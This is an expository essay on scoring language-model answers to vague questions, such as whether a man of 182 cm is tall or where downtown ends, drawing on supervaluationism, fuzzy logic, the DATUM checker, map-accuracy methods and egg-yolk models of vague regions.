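Researchers in machine learning arrived at the best-case rule by another route. Training data often contain labels that narrow down the right value without fixing it, such as a height recorded only as "between 180 and 184 cm". Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, proposes to measure a prediction against the member of the set that suits it best. If Y is the set of values the label allows, ŷ is the prediction and L is the ordinary loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), the new loss is

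min { L(y, ŷ) : y in Y }.

With squared error, a prediction of 183 cm for the man in this example has a loss of 0, and a prediction of 186 cm has a loss of (186 − 184)² = 4. If the label is the set {yes, no}, either answer has a loss of 0, just as "yes" and "no" both score 1 under the best-case rule. Campagner (2023) calls methods that take the smallest loss optimistic and methods that take the largest loss pessimistic, which correspond to the best and worst cases here. *Learning from Imprecise Data* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Couso, 2019) covers adjustments to both variants.

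Hüllermeier's argument for taking the smallest loss depends on there being a true value to find. He imagines fitting a straight line to data in which each measurement is an interval. If the relationship really is linear, a choice of points within the intervals that lies close to a line is more plausible than one that is scattered. Training thus fits the model and fills in the missing values together. This makes sense for the man whose record the clinic lost, because he had a definite height, but not for the man of 182 cm, because there is no missing label to recover.

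Hüllermeier himself distinguishes sets that describe incomplete knowledge of a precise value from data for which the set is the right value. The "daily sunshine duration" may be of the second kind, since a precise figure for it would arguably not mean much. He suggests that in such cases a model should learn to predict the set. For "tall", that favours teaching a model to give the borderline answer. A grader who prefers the best-case rule for vague questions therefore has to defend it as tolerance rather than rely on Hüllermeier's reason.

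His method has another safeguard that a grader lacks, because a straight line can't be adjusted to each data point separately, whereas a language model can answer each question independently. If the grader picks the most favourable cut-off for each question, a model gets full marks for saying "yes" about 182 cm and "no" about 184 cm, even though no single cut-off makes both answers right. To prevent this, the grader can mark all the answers under each cut-off in turn and then take the best total. Cut-offs from 176 to 182 cm make only the first answer right, those at 183 and 184 cm make both wrong, and the one at 185 cm makes only the second right. The model therefore gets one mark out of two for its contradictory answers.

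### Supervaluations with numbers

Classic supervaluationism treats 177 cm and 184 cm alike, since calling a man of either height tall is neither supertrue nor superfalse. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) replaces the three verdicts with a number. Each admissible way of making the language precise receives a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the value of a statement is the total weight of the ways that make it true. The value is therefore 1 if the statement is true on all of them and 0 if it is false on all of them. With ten equally weighted cut-offs, the value is the share of cut-offs that make the statement true.

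Iacona and Iaquinto prove that these values obey the rules of probability, unlike degrees of truth under an older rule, which makes "A and B" as true as its less true half. They discuss a man drifting off to sleep, at the moment when "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true. If each has the value 0.5, the older rule also gives 0.5 to "he is awake and he is asleep". On their account, the value can be 0, because he is not both under any admissible way of making the words precise.

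Numerical scores also distinguish claims that a three-way verdict would treat alike. "A man of 1.75 m is tall and a man of 1.74 m is not" sounds bad, but the reverse sounds worse. Iacona and Iaquinto give the first statement a very low value and its reverse a value of 0. In the running example, "A man of 183 cm is tall and a man of 182 cm is not" gets 0.1, because only the cut-off at 183 cm makes it true, and its reverse gets 0.

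The sorites paradox then works like a lottery. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket will very probably lose, yet it would be absurd to conclude that they all will. "If a man of 185 cm is tall, so is a man of 184 cm" is true on nine of the ten cut-offs, and so is each step after it down to 175 cm. The argument starts from a supertrue statement and takes ten steps, each with a shortfall of 0.1. Together the shortfalls add up to 1, which is enough to bring the conclusion's value down to 0. A grader who marks each step of a model's reasoning and averages the marks would therefore give 0.9 to a chain that ends in a statement that is false on every cut-off.

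One can read the 0.7 for "a man of 182 cm is tall" either as how true the statement is or as how far a reasonable person should accept it. Iacona and Iaquinto think the case for their method is strongest on the second reading, which fits any theory of vagueness. Even an epistemicist can say that the statement deserves acceptance to degree 0.7, while holding that it is either true or false and nobody knows which. A grader can therefore use the share without deciding whether hidden boundaries exist. This doesn't settle whether a model should state 0.7 as its confidence.

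### DATUM, a checker for answers about maps

*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) describes a working system that marks answers this way. The system checks a language model's reasoning about places against the coordinates and listings that come with the question. First, a language model translates the question and the reasoning into exact statements. Where a table that Wang drew up in advance gives several admissible readings of the wording, the system makes a separate copy for each. A fixed program then checks the answer under every reading. An answer that holds under all of them is correct, one that fails under all of them is wrong, and one that holds under some and fails under others is "contingent". Wang takes this three-way verdict from Fine.

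One question asks for the direction of the Little Mermaid statue from Copenhagen Central Station and offers only north, south, east and west. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified the statue as both north and east of the station and chose north. The compass bearing is 44.0°, just inside the northern quarter, which ends at 45°. But the raw coordinates differ more in longitude than in latitude, so comparing them gives east. The two methods disagree because a degree of longitude covers less ground than a degree of latitude in Copenhagen. DATUM reported that "north" is correct by bearing but not by raw coordinates. The language models that Wang used as judges disagreed about whether "north" was right, and none of them identified the wording as the source of the dispute.

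An answer to an ambiguous question is still wrong if it fails under every reading of the question. Another item requires finding the latest time to leave a botanical garden in Cape Town and still visit an aquarium before it closes, but its options omit AM and PM. GPT-4o gave the earliest departure instead of the latest. DATUM tried every combination of morning and afternoon and marked the answer wrong because it failed under all of them.

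Wang tested DATUM on GPT-4o's answers to 585 questions, of which 158 were wrong. The results were measured by F1, which combines the share of a checker's rejections that are justified with the share of wrong answers it catches; a perfect checker scores 1. When the best two of six language models did the translation, DATUM scored 0.95 and reached a verdict on 85 to 87% of the questions. With the other four, it scored 0.86 to 0.89 and decided 61 to 73%. The alternatives, in which language models judged the answers, solved the questions afresh or did both, scored between 0.44 and 0.81. F1 ignores undecided questions, which favours checkers that leave more questions undecided, but this doesn't explain DATUM's higher scores. With GPT-6 Sol, methods that decided only when a judge and a fresh solution agreed covered 79 to 82% of the questions and still scored no more than 0.80.

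Checking several readings contributed little to this result. Only two of the 585 answers were contingent, and Wang counted them as undecided. When the system picked one reading at random, its score fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. The experiment shows that a three-way checker is feasible and does no harm on ordinary questions, but it provides hardly any evidence about a test of borderline cases.

Most of Wang's readings are also separate meanings, like those of an ambiguous question. In the table, for example, a trip may or may not return to its start, the time in an itinerary may be for arrival or departure, and a road mentioned twice in a route may mean the first or the last mention. The person asking could settle any of these by saying which they meant. To treat "north" as vague, the system would have to vary the width of the northern sector in small steps. If the cut-off for "north" could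 be any whole number of degrees from 23° to 45° from due north, the statue's bearing of 44° would count as north on two of the 23 cut-offs, or about 0.09 of them.

DATUM comes closer to real vagueness when it judges whether a distance is close enough. GPT-4o put a restaurant 3.647 km from a hotel when the right figure was 3.45 km. DATUM accepted this because one of the two question sets had a tolerance of 5% or half a kilometre, whichever is larger. Two language models acting as judges applied their own tolerances and rejected it. "Close enough" has no exact boundary. When Wang removed the tolerance, the F1 score dropped to 0.75. Each question set in the experiment had a single tolerance policy, but the design also allows several, each with its own copy of the question. An answer that passed only under the looser policies would then be contingent, much as "yes" is for the man of 182 cm.

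### Who decides which cut-offs are admissible

The scores depend on which cut-offs someone chooses to list. If the running example had used cut-offs from 171 to 180 cm, "yes" about the man of 182 cm would be supertrue. With cut-offs from 180 to 189 cm, its share would be 0.3. Wang accepts that the program can record but not determine which readings are admissible, and would leave that decision to geographers and the conventions of the people concerned. DATUM also misses any ambiguity that was left out of the table.

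One reply is that writing an ordinary answer key involves the same kind of decision. A test writer who enters "yes" for 182 cm has excluded the cut-offs at 183, 184 and 185 cm without saying so. A published list of admissible cut-offs at least lets critics see what the test writer assumed and rescore the answers with a different list.

Not every cut-off can go on the list. Williams counts an interpretation as admissible only if it doesn't conflict with the regular ways in which speakers agree and disagree. If nearly everyone calls a 190 cm man tall, a cut-off at 195 cm is inadmissible. Where usage doesn't settle the matter, purpose may help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson grants that a judge can't tell better than anyone else whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but thinks that someone who knows what the legislators intended may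 be better able to say whether it should count as drunk driving. A question's purpose can narrow the list in the same way, though "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" comes with no purpose.

These replies protect the share rule better than they protect the other two rules. Suppose a critic persuades the test writer to add an eccentric eleventh cut-off at 190 cm. "Yes" about a man of 186 cm was supertrue, but the new cut-off lowers its worst case from 1 to 0 and raises the best case for "no" from 0 to 1. The share for "yes" falls only to 10/11, or about 0.91. If the new cut-off gets a weight of 0.01, the share is 0.99, but the worst case for "yes" is still 0 and the best case for "no" is still 1.

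Someone has to choose the weights too, which raises the same question. Williams suggests that weights could reflect how well each interpretation fits the facts that give words their meaning, but admits that any such measure is likely to be controversial. If the ten original cut-offs have weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so that those in the middle count most, the share for "yes" at 182 cm rises from 0.7 to 0.8. It would be unwise to read much into a difference that a reasonable change of weights can produce.

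### The unclear edges of "borderline"

"Borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own, just as it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when day ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The key with three entries has this problem at both ends of the borderline range, because nothing in the use of "tall" supports an exact line at 176 or 185 cm. Adding an entry for borderline cases of "borderline" would only require more lines.

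Several philosophers, including Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion. Nobody in ordinary life talks about borderline borderline cases, which gives their view some support. Their opponents answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, but that a confusing phrase can still make sense, as "she knows that he knows that she knows" does. They add that one can build a sorites argument with "borderline" as easily as with "tall". Siding with the sceptics does little to help a test writer, who still has to decide how to classify a man of 185 cm in the answer key.

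Iacona and Iaquinto suggest that some cut-offs are more admissible than others, and that weights capture this better than a list with a sharp boundary. They concede that weighting doesn't solve the problem, since the weights are exact and ordinary language isn't. Weights still help with scoring, because a misplaced boundary then changes a model's score very little. Under the worst-case rule, the score for "yes" jumps from 0 to 1 between 184.9 and 185 cm. Under the share rule, it rises from 0.9 to 1 with equal weights and from 0.97 to 1 with weights that favour the middle.

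A test writer who needs three definite verdicts can instead leave out heights near the edges of the borderline range. One way is to draw up a narrow list of cut-offs, say from 178 to 183 cm, and a wide one, say from 174 to 187 cm, and keep only questions on which the two lists agree. Men of 187 cm or more are tall on both lists, men below 174 cm are not tall on either, and men from 178 cm up to 183 cm are borderline on both. The test leaves out everyone else. The limits of the excluded zones are still arbitrary, but a mistake about them now adds or removes a question instead of causing a good answer to be marked wrong.

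Fine has since moved away from the view on which all these keys are based. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2020 he denied that any single case can be borderline on its own. He now thinks vagueness belongs to a range of cases. On this view, someone who goes through the heights from 200 down to 150 cm must suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular height. If he is right, no key can mark "borderline" as the required answer for 182 cm. A grader would have to ask about the whole series and check that the model withholds a verdict at some point.

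## Scoring by degree of membership

A grader who supposes that "tall" could have any of ten exact meanings, each with its own cut-off, can calculate the share of cut-offs that a man reaches, a number from 0 to 1. Degree theorists don't suppose any exact meanings. They think "tall" fits some people better than others, and for them 0.7 measures how well it fits a man of 182 cm.

### Fuzzy sets and degrees of truth

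An ordinary set, such as the set of prime numbers, either contains a thing or doesn't. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. A fuzzy set's membership function gives each thing a number from 0 (not a member) to 1 (fully a member).

A simple membership function for "tall" is 0 up to 175 cm, rises by 0.1 per centimetre, and is 1 from 185 cm. Between 175 and 185 cm, a height of h centimetres has degree (h − 175)/10. At whole centimetres this equals the share of the ten cut-offs that the height meets, but the function also rises in between, so a man of 182.5 cm gets 0.75. Égré's bell curve of thresholds gives a smooth S-shaped alternative.

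| Height | Ramp | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0 | 0.02 |
| 175 cm | 0 | 0.16 |
| 178 cm | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 180 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 182 cm | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 185 cm | 1 | 0.84 |
| 190 cm | 1 | 0.98 |

Engineers can use fuzzy sets without any opinion about truth. Degree theories of truth add that the statement "A man of 182 cm is tall" is true to degree 0.7. Nicholas Smith defends such a theory in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). The theory's main attraction is that a small difference in height makes only a small difference in truth, so "he is tall" never switches from true to false within a millimetre. Each one-centimetre step of the sorites paradox falls short of full truth by at most 0.1, as it did on Iacona and Iaquinto's account.

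### The rules for "and", "or" and "not"

A degree theorist also needs rules for compound statements. In the usual rules, given by Ripley (2011) in *Contradictions at the borders*, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and "A or B" takes the larger. If a man of 182 cm is tall to degree 0.7, then "he is not tall" is true to degree 0.3, and "he is tall or he is not" is true only to degree 0.7.

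The problem is worst in the middle of the range. At 180 cm, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" both have degree 0.5, so "he is tall and not tall" also has degree 0.5, even though it is false wherever the cut-off is placed. Fine considered it obviously false, and critics of fuzzy theories often cite the 0.5 as an objection.

Changing the rule for "and" removes this problem but creates another. Łukasiewicz logic, a system from the 1920s, has a second, stronger "and". A statement that joins two claims with it gets the sum of their degrees minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) describes the system in detail. Under this rule, "tall and not tall" always gets 0. But at 180 cm, where "he is tall" gets 0.5, "he is tall and he is tall" also gets 0.

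| Statement | Smaller degree | Strong "and" | Share of cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A man of 180 cm is tall and so is a man of 181 cm" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "A man of 181 cm is tall and a man of 180 cm is not" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "A man of 180 cm is tall and not tall" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two statements in the table both combine a part of degree 0.5 with a part of degree 0.6. Any rule that uses only those degrees has to treat the two statements alike, yet the first is much easier to accept. The share of cut-offs can be at most the smaller degree and at least the value given by the strong "and". A key made of degrees is therefore safe for simple statements, but a grader marking compound ones also needs to know how the parts are connected.

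### Whether people accept "tall and not tall"

If ordinary speakers agreed that "tall and not tall" is plainly false, that would favour the cut-offs. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 Canadian undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up. The students marked four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". Their answers about a man of 5 feet 11 inches, or about 180 cm, were as follows:

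| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall" | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| "Not tall" | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| "Tall and not tall" | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| "Neither tall nor not tall" | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall" alone. None of the rules for "and" lets a compound score higher than any of its parts. Of the 34 students who accepted the contradiction, 11 had marked both halves false and only one had marked both true.

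Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by the way people interpret each other in conversation. When "tall" is used on its own, listeners interpret it strictly, as "tall wherever you draw the line", and on that reading the man is neither tall nor "not tall". Nobody could be both in the strict sense, so listeners interpret "tall and not tall" loosely, to mean that he is tall on one way of drawing the line and not on another. Égré derives a similar pattern from a model in which speakers shift their standard, as they do between "tall" and "clearly tall".

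Ripley ran a test that allowed for partial agreement. 149 students in North Carolina saw seven pairs of a circle and a square on a screen. The shapes were far apart in the first pair and touching in the last. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was highest for the third pair, at 4.1. The middle of the scale is 4, so this result seems to fit the usual fuzzy rule, under which such a sentence is at most half true.

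But the average is misleading because the students disagreed about which pair was the borderline one. The students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half of the students gave some pair a 6 or a 7. A degree theorist could reply that students may have used a 7 to express half-agreement, but then it is hard to see what they would have used a 4 for. Ripley, who believes that borderline contradictions are true, must instead explain why the 5.3 was not closer to 7. Fourteen students gave every pair a 1, as someone who regards all contradictions as false should.

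Some students rated a shorter sentence, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and it got about as much agreement as the longer version. The shorter sentence uses the phrase "near the square" only once, so people probably didn't accept the longer one by changing what the phrase meant halfway through.

These results suggest that "he's tall and he isn't" is often a way of saying that he is a borderline case, so I don't think they support a fuzzy rule for "and". A grader who gets this sentence as a reply should treat it as the answer "borderline", which is right for a man of 180 cm and wrong for one of 200 cm. If it appears in a chain of reasoning, the grader should go by the cut-offs and give it 0, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

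### Marking a yes, a no and a number

Suppose the key gives the man of 182 cm a degree of 0.7. The simplest way to mark a committed answer is to use the degree as credit, so "yes" earns 0.7 and "no" earns 0.3, just as under the share rule. A graded answer states its own degree, so the grader scores it by its distance from the key, such as the squared difference, with lower scores being better. If "yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "borderline" as 0.5, the grader can use this measure for every answer.

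| Answer | 182 cm (key 0.7) | 184 cm (key 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| "No" | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| "Tall to degree 0.7" | 0 | 0.04 |
| "He's a borderline case" | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The formula is the Brier score with the degree of membership in place of the outcome, so the grader doesn't have to choose between yes and no. Squaring the distance is also optional here, because when the key is 0.7, an answer of 0.7 is closest either way.

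The value of 0.5 for "borderline" is a convention, and it penalizes some correct answers. "Borderline" scores better than "yes" only where the key is below 0.75, which means for men shorter than 182.5 cm. A man of 184 cm is still a borderline case, since he misses one of the ten cut-offs, but a model that answers "borderline" scores far worse than one that answers "yes". The grader could instead accept "borderline" for every degree strictly between 0 and 1, though this brings back sharp boundaries at 175 and 185 cm.

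### A precedent from map-making

Geographers have a similar problem. A vegetation map gives each place one label, such as "conifer forest" or "hardwood forest", but forests contain every mixture of the two. Adding a label for mixed forest only creates two new boundaries. Geographers traditionally check a map by visiting a sample of places, deciding on the one correct label for each, and counting the matches, much as a grader does with an answer key.

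Gopal and Woodcock (1994), in *Theory and Methods for Accuracy Assessment of Thematic Maps*, proposed that an expert should rate every possible label at each site, without knowing which one the map uses. They had recorded how experts talk about maps in the field and found that they reliably distinguish five levels:

1. absolutely wrong
2. understandable but wrong
3. reasonable or acceptable
4. good
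5. absolutely right

The map then gets two scores. One is the share of sites where no label is rated higher than the map's. The other is the share where the map's label is rated at least 3. Gopal and Woodcock illustrated the method with invented data for 40 sites, ten for each of four labels.

| Map label | Best label | Acceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 80% |
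| D | 60% | 80% |
| All sites | 65% | 80% |

By the first score, C is the worst label and B is as good as D. The second score shows that most of C's errors would cause a user no trouble, while all of B's would. Gopal and Woodcock also take the rating of the map's label and subtract the highest rating given to any other label. The result runs from −4 for the worst error to 4 when the map's label fits perfectly and no other label fits at all, so it separates small errors from large ones.

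They also count how many labels are acceptable at each site. All six of C's mismatches occur at sites with two acceptable labels, which suggests the map-maker had trouble with mixed ground. Errors at sites with only one acceptable label would mean the mapping fails even in clear cases. A developer could sort a model's errors the same way to find out whether the model gets clear questions wrong or only picks the second-best answer to unclear ones.

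*Using a Mensuration Approach with FIA Vegetation Plot Data* (Gill, Milliken and colleagues, 2000) reports both scores for a real map of the Modoc National Forest in California.

| Part of the map | Best label | Acceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| General type of vegetation | 86.9% | 95.5% |
| Conifer types | 59.5% | 89.8% |
| Shrub classes | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| Tree size | 62.1% | 87.4% |

The shrub labels score poorly if only the best label counts, but about nine in ten are acceptable, a slightly higher share than for tree size. For tree size, Gill and colleagues calculated the ratings from measured trunks instead of asking experts. On one plot, the average trunk diameter was 56.1 cm. The size class from about 30 to 61 cm got a 5, the class above it got a 4 because the average was close to its boundary, and the class below got a 2. Gill and colleagues warn that the share of acceptable labels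 depends on the tolerances behind such ratings. Widening the tolerances can raise that share without improving the map.

To use the method on the man of 182 cm, raters would score each possible reply. They might give "he's a borderline case" a 5, "yes" a 4 and "no" a 2. The borderline answer would then be the best, but "yes" would also be acceptable. Raters can score the borderline answer directly, but a grader who works through the cut-offs one at a time can't.

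The raters should give their ratings before they see the model's reply. Gopal and Woodcock note that an expert who knows the map's label tends to ask whether it is acceptable, while one who doesn't know it looks for the best label. They add that published accuracy figures often leave out which of the two the expert did. Someone who reads a model's "yes" and then decides whether it is right is probably also judging whether it is acceptable. Raters also differ in leniency, a problem that Gopal and Woodcock left for later research.

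Their scores also work only for maps that give each place a single label. *Evaluation of Fuzzy Partitions* (2000) objects to converting a graded classification into single labels before checking it, because this discards all the quantitative information. A grader who rounded "tall to degree 0.6" up to "yes" would make the same mistake. The squared difference is the better measure for such answers.

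### Why 0.70 and not 0.71

The standard objection to degrees of truth is that they replace a vague word with an absurdly precise number. Marra quotes the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, who asks what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Even Smith agrees that "Bob is bald" cannot have a single correct degree of truth.

Marra argues that the objection combines two questions, though he doesn't claim to answer it. One is a question of logic. Suppose "he is tall" has degree 0.70, and someone lists every fully true statement that can be built from only "he is tall" and words like "not" and "if". Would the list be different for 0.71? In Łukasiewicz logic it would, because each degree has its own list. The numbers are therefore no finer than the distinctions the logic can express.

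The other question is what the statements on such a list mean when they are about an actual man. Marra answers this for three degrees. At 1 the man is indisputably tall, at 0 he is indisputably not tall, and at 0.5 "he is tall" is exactly as true as "he is not tall". Similarly, at two-thirds "he is tall" would be exactly twice as true as "he is not tall". But it is hard to say what about a man, or about the way people speak, could make one statement exactly twice as true as another. Marra leaves this open, and it is the part of the objection that matters to someone writing an answer key.

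A grader can tolerate some arbitrariness in the second decimal. If the key has 0.70 and a model gives 0.71, the squared difference is 0.0001. If the model follows the S-shaped curve and gives 0.66, the squared difference is 0.0016, compared with 0.49 for a plain "no". Ranking two models by differences as small as 0.0001 or 0.0016 would be a mistake. The choice of curve matters more at the edges, because a man of 185 cm is a clear case on the ramp but has a degree of only 0.84 on the S-shaped curve.

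### Degrees as shares of speakers

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern also complains that nobody can say where a degree of 0.3 comes from. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018), he suggests reading the degree of a statement as the fraction of speakers for whom it is true. If 70 of 100 speakers who know that a man is 182 cm tall would call him tall, the degree is 0.7. The speakers need to know his height because otherwise the fraction would also reflect their ignorance. Halpern expects most degrees to be close to 0 or 1, since people could hardly communicate without largely agreeing on how to use words.

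On this reading, the figure is 0.70 rather than 0.71 because it comes from a count of speakers, which has a margin of error. With 100 speakers the standard error is about 0.05, too large to distinguish the two figures. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 8,400 speakers.

Halpern accepts that the usual rule for "and", which derives the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts, fails in his model. If 50 of 100 speakers call a man tall and 50 call him rich, anywhere from 0 to 50 of them may call him both. Halpern keeps the usual rule for "not", since every speaker in his model counts the man as either tall or not tall, never both. "Tall and not tall" therefore always has degree 0.

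The students who looked at the police line-up did not behave like Halpern's speakers. For the man of about 180 cm, 46.1% of them accepted "tall", 25.0% accepted "not tall", and 44.7% accepted the contradiction "tall and not tall". The first two figures should have added up to 100%. A developer who collected degrees of membership by survey would get a different number for "not tall" depending on whether the survey counted people who accepted "not tall" or people who rejected "tall".

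Halpern's reading also leaves out hesitation within a single speaker. Suppose all 100 speakers think a man of 180 cm is sort of tall. A degree theorist would put him near 0.5. On Halpern's reading, his degree is 0 if none of the speakers would call him tall without qualification. If they have to answer yes or no, his degree depends on how each of them settles the doubt. Halpern notes that speakers could easily be allowed to give neither answer. A developer who takes degrees from such a count should offer "borderline" as an answer and report those answers separately.

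## Regions with a definite core and an unclear edge

A model may have to say where downtown is, or which counties make up Southern California. The answer key often needs only two lines on a map, an inner line around the places that certainly belong and an outer line beyond which nothing does. Recording a degree of membership for every street would be laborious and hard to defend.

### Yolk, white and egg

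Lehmann and Cohn introduced the egg-yolk model in 1994 to combine databases that classified things differently, and Cohn and Gotts then applied it to space. The places that certainly belong to a region form its yolk, the doubtful places around them form the white, and the two together make up the egg. London lies in the yolk of "southern England", and places north of London but south of Birmingham lie in the white.

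In *A Mereological Approach to Representing Spatial Vagueness*, Gotts and Cohn also define a "crisping", a sharper version of a region. A crisping has a larger yolk, a smaller egg or both, but it keeps all of the old yolk and stays within the old egg. When no white is left, the region has an exact boundary, much as "tall" does once someone picks an admissible cut-off. They assume that a vague region with one crisping always has another that conflicts with it, so sharpening involves a choice.

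Gotts and Cohn describe the yolk and the egg as only cautious limits, and say that not every boundary between them is reasonable. This is their answer to the objection that the model replaces one artificial line with two. For the region "beside my desk", the yolk might be a 10 cm cube close to the desk and the egg a 50 m cube around it. The small cube plus a thin layer at the very top of the large one lies between these limits, but nobody would call that region "beside my desk". The model does not specify exactly which boundaries are reasonable.

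The same two lines can also represent ignorance. A mineral deposit may have a fairly definite edge that surveyors haven't found yet, and each new survey shrinks the zone between the lines, but no survey will shrink that zone for southern England. *Vague Regions* (Erwig and Schneider, 1997) uses a similar pair of zones for a lake that shrinks in dry periods and grows in rainy ones. A question about the lake's extent needs only a date. A test writer who borrows such a map should first find out why the zone between the lines is doubtful.

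### Relations between two vague regions

Two regions with exact boundaries can be separate, overlap partly or coincide, or either can lie inside the other, which makes five possible relations. For two vague regions, we have to compare egg with egg, yolk with yolk, and each yolk with the other region's egg. Five relations in each of these four comparisons would give 625 combinations, but most are impossible because each yolk has to lie inside its own egg. Gotts and Cohn count 46 possible combinations, and adding up the combinations for each relation between the eggs gives the same total.

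| Relation between the eggs | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| Separate | 1 |
| Identical | 5 |
| First inside second | 11 |
| Second inside first | 11 |
| Partly overlapping | 18 |
| Total | 46 |

If the eggs are separate, the yolks must be too. If the eggs are identical, only the relation between the yolks can vary, and it can be any of the five.

Beaubouef, Petry and Ladner, in *Spatial Data Methods and Vague Regions*, list which relations remain possible for each of 46 combinations once both regions get exact boundaries. If identical regions count as parts of each other, the answer to "Is the first region part of the second?" is yes wherever the boundaries go in 2 combinations, no in 15, and dependent on the boundaries in the other 29. These figures don't show how common each combination is on real maps. "Is London part of southern England?" has a definite yes, because any reasonable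 boundary for London lies inside any reasonable boundary for southern England. A checker like DATUM would give the 29 combinations that depend on the boundaries the verdict "contingent", and Wang cites egg-yolk regions among DATUM's forerunners.

Some questions about a pair of regions can be settled while others stay open. Bittner (2026), in *Quantized Mereology*, describes a soil chemist who finds a fern growing in highly acidic soil. This shows that the fern habitat and the acidic region overlap, but not whether either contains the other. A grader should therefore write a separate answer-key entry for each question.

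### Broad boundaries and rough sets

Clementini and Di Felice built a similar model that widens a region's boundary line into a band and has 44 relations instead of 46. Verstraete (2012), in *Deriving topological concepts for fuzzy regions*, considers the difference minor and attributes it mainly to Clementini and Di Felice's assumptions, for example that the band is small compared with the area inside it. A grader can use either model, though a very vague region may have a band too wide for that assumption.

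Rough sets start from a map already divided into cells, such as grid squares. The cells wholly inside a region form its lower approximation, and all the cells that overlap it, even partly, form its upper approximation. This version also gives 46 relations. Beaubouef and colleagues describe a grid square labelled "airport" next to one labelled "meadow", where either square may contain some of both. A finer grid shrinks the doubtful zone around an airport, but no grid is fine enough to show where the Midwest ends, which is the example Beaubouef and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

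All three models treat all places between the core and the outer limit alike. Verstraete thinks this makes them less useful, since a street just outside the core has the same status as one just inside the outer limit, and prefers to give every location its own degree of membership. Gotts and Cohn regard such numbers as "essentially arbitrary", and mention that the egg-yolk model can have more than two nested zones. A grader who mainly wants to catch bad answers loses little by using only two boundaries, but loses more when ranking several acceptable answers.

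### Scoring an outline or a list

Suppose a city's downtown has a core of 40 square km and an outer limit that encloses 100, and a model has to draw it. Against any exact boundary, the error is the area on which the model's outline and that boundary disagree. Under the best-case rule, the grader uses whichever boundary between core and limit suits the outline best. In the doubtful zone that boundary can simply follow the outline, so no error arises there. What remains is

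error = core missed + area beyond the outer limit.

An outline that contains the whole core and stays within the limit has no error and scores 1. For other outlines, the grader can divide the error by the area of the core and subtract the result from 1, with 0 as the lowest score. A model that draws nothing then scores 0.

One model draws a region of 70 square km that includes the whole core and stays within the limit, so it scores 1. A second model draws 90 square km, of which 30 lie in the core, 45 in the doubtful zone and 15 beyond the limit. It also misses 10 square km of the core, so its error is 15 + 10 = 25 square km and its score is 1 − 25/40, or about 0.38.

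A worst-case grader would use the boundary least favourable to each outline, which disagrees with that outline everywhere in the doubtful zone. This adds 60 square km to every model's error, so the best case and the worst case rank all outlines in the same order, provided every boundary between the two lines is admissible.

The usual alternative is to store one reference boundary and divide the area it shares with the model's outline by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose the reference consists of the core and 30 of the 60 doubtful square km. The first model's outline happens to include only the other 30, while the second model's includes all of the reference's 30.

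| Outline | Core-and-limit score | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The core alone (40 square km) | 1 | 0.57 |
| Everything up to the limit (100 square km) | 1 | 0.70 |
| First model (70 square km) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Second model (90 square km) | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Scoring against the single reference lowers the scores of three acceptable outlines and ranks the second model, which made real mistakes, above the first. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) has language models draw boxes around places described in words, and scores each box by its overlap with a single reference box. When the models were given the centre coordinates of places mentioned in the description, their boxes were often larger and less precise. If a description is vague, this score can't show how much of the extra area could reasonably count as part of the place.

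The core-and-limit rule gives full marks to an answer consisting of the core plus a thin strip along the outer limit, which is as absurd as the layer above the desk. Gotts and Cohn suggest adding conditions for particular applications, such as keeping a region's proportions. A grader could require a single connected piece without holes. Averaging the error over many admissible boundaries would also penalize the strip, if few of them enclose it. But like the share rule for "tall", averaging favours a single line, the one around the places that more than half of the boundaries enclose.

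For lists, the grader can count items instead of measuring areas. *GeAR* (2025), a paper on document retrieval, reproduces a passage in which the traditional definition of Southern California has eight counties and a more extensive one adds Kern and San Luis Obispo. If the eight are the core and the ten are the limit, a list gets full marks if it includes all eight and nothing outside the ten. A list that leaves out Imperial and adds Fresno has two errors and scores 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Measuring by area would give different results because San Bernardino County is many times the size of Orange County.

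### Finding the core and the limit

A test writer usually can't look up these boundaries. According to *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025), databases of place names almost always give coordinates and a type of place, but often little else. Coordinates for the middle of downtown don't show where downtown ends.

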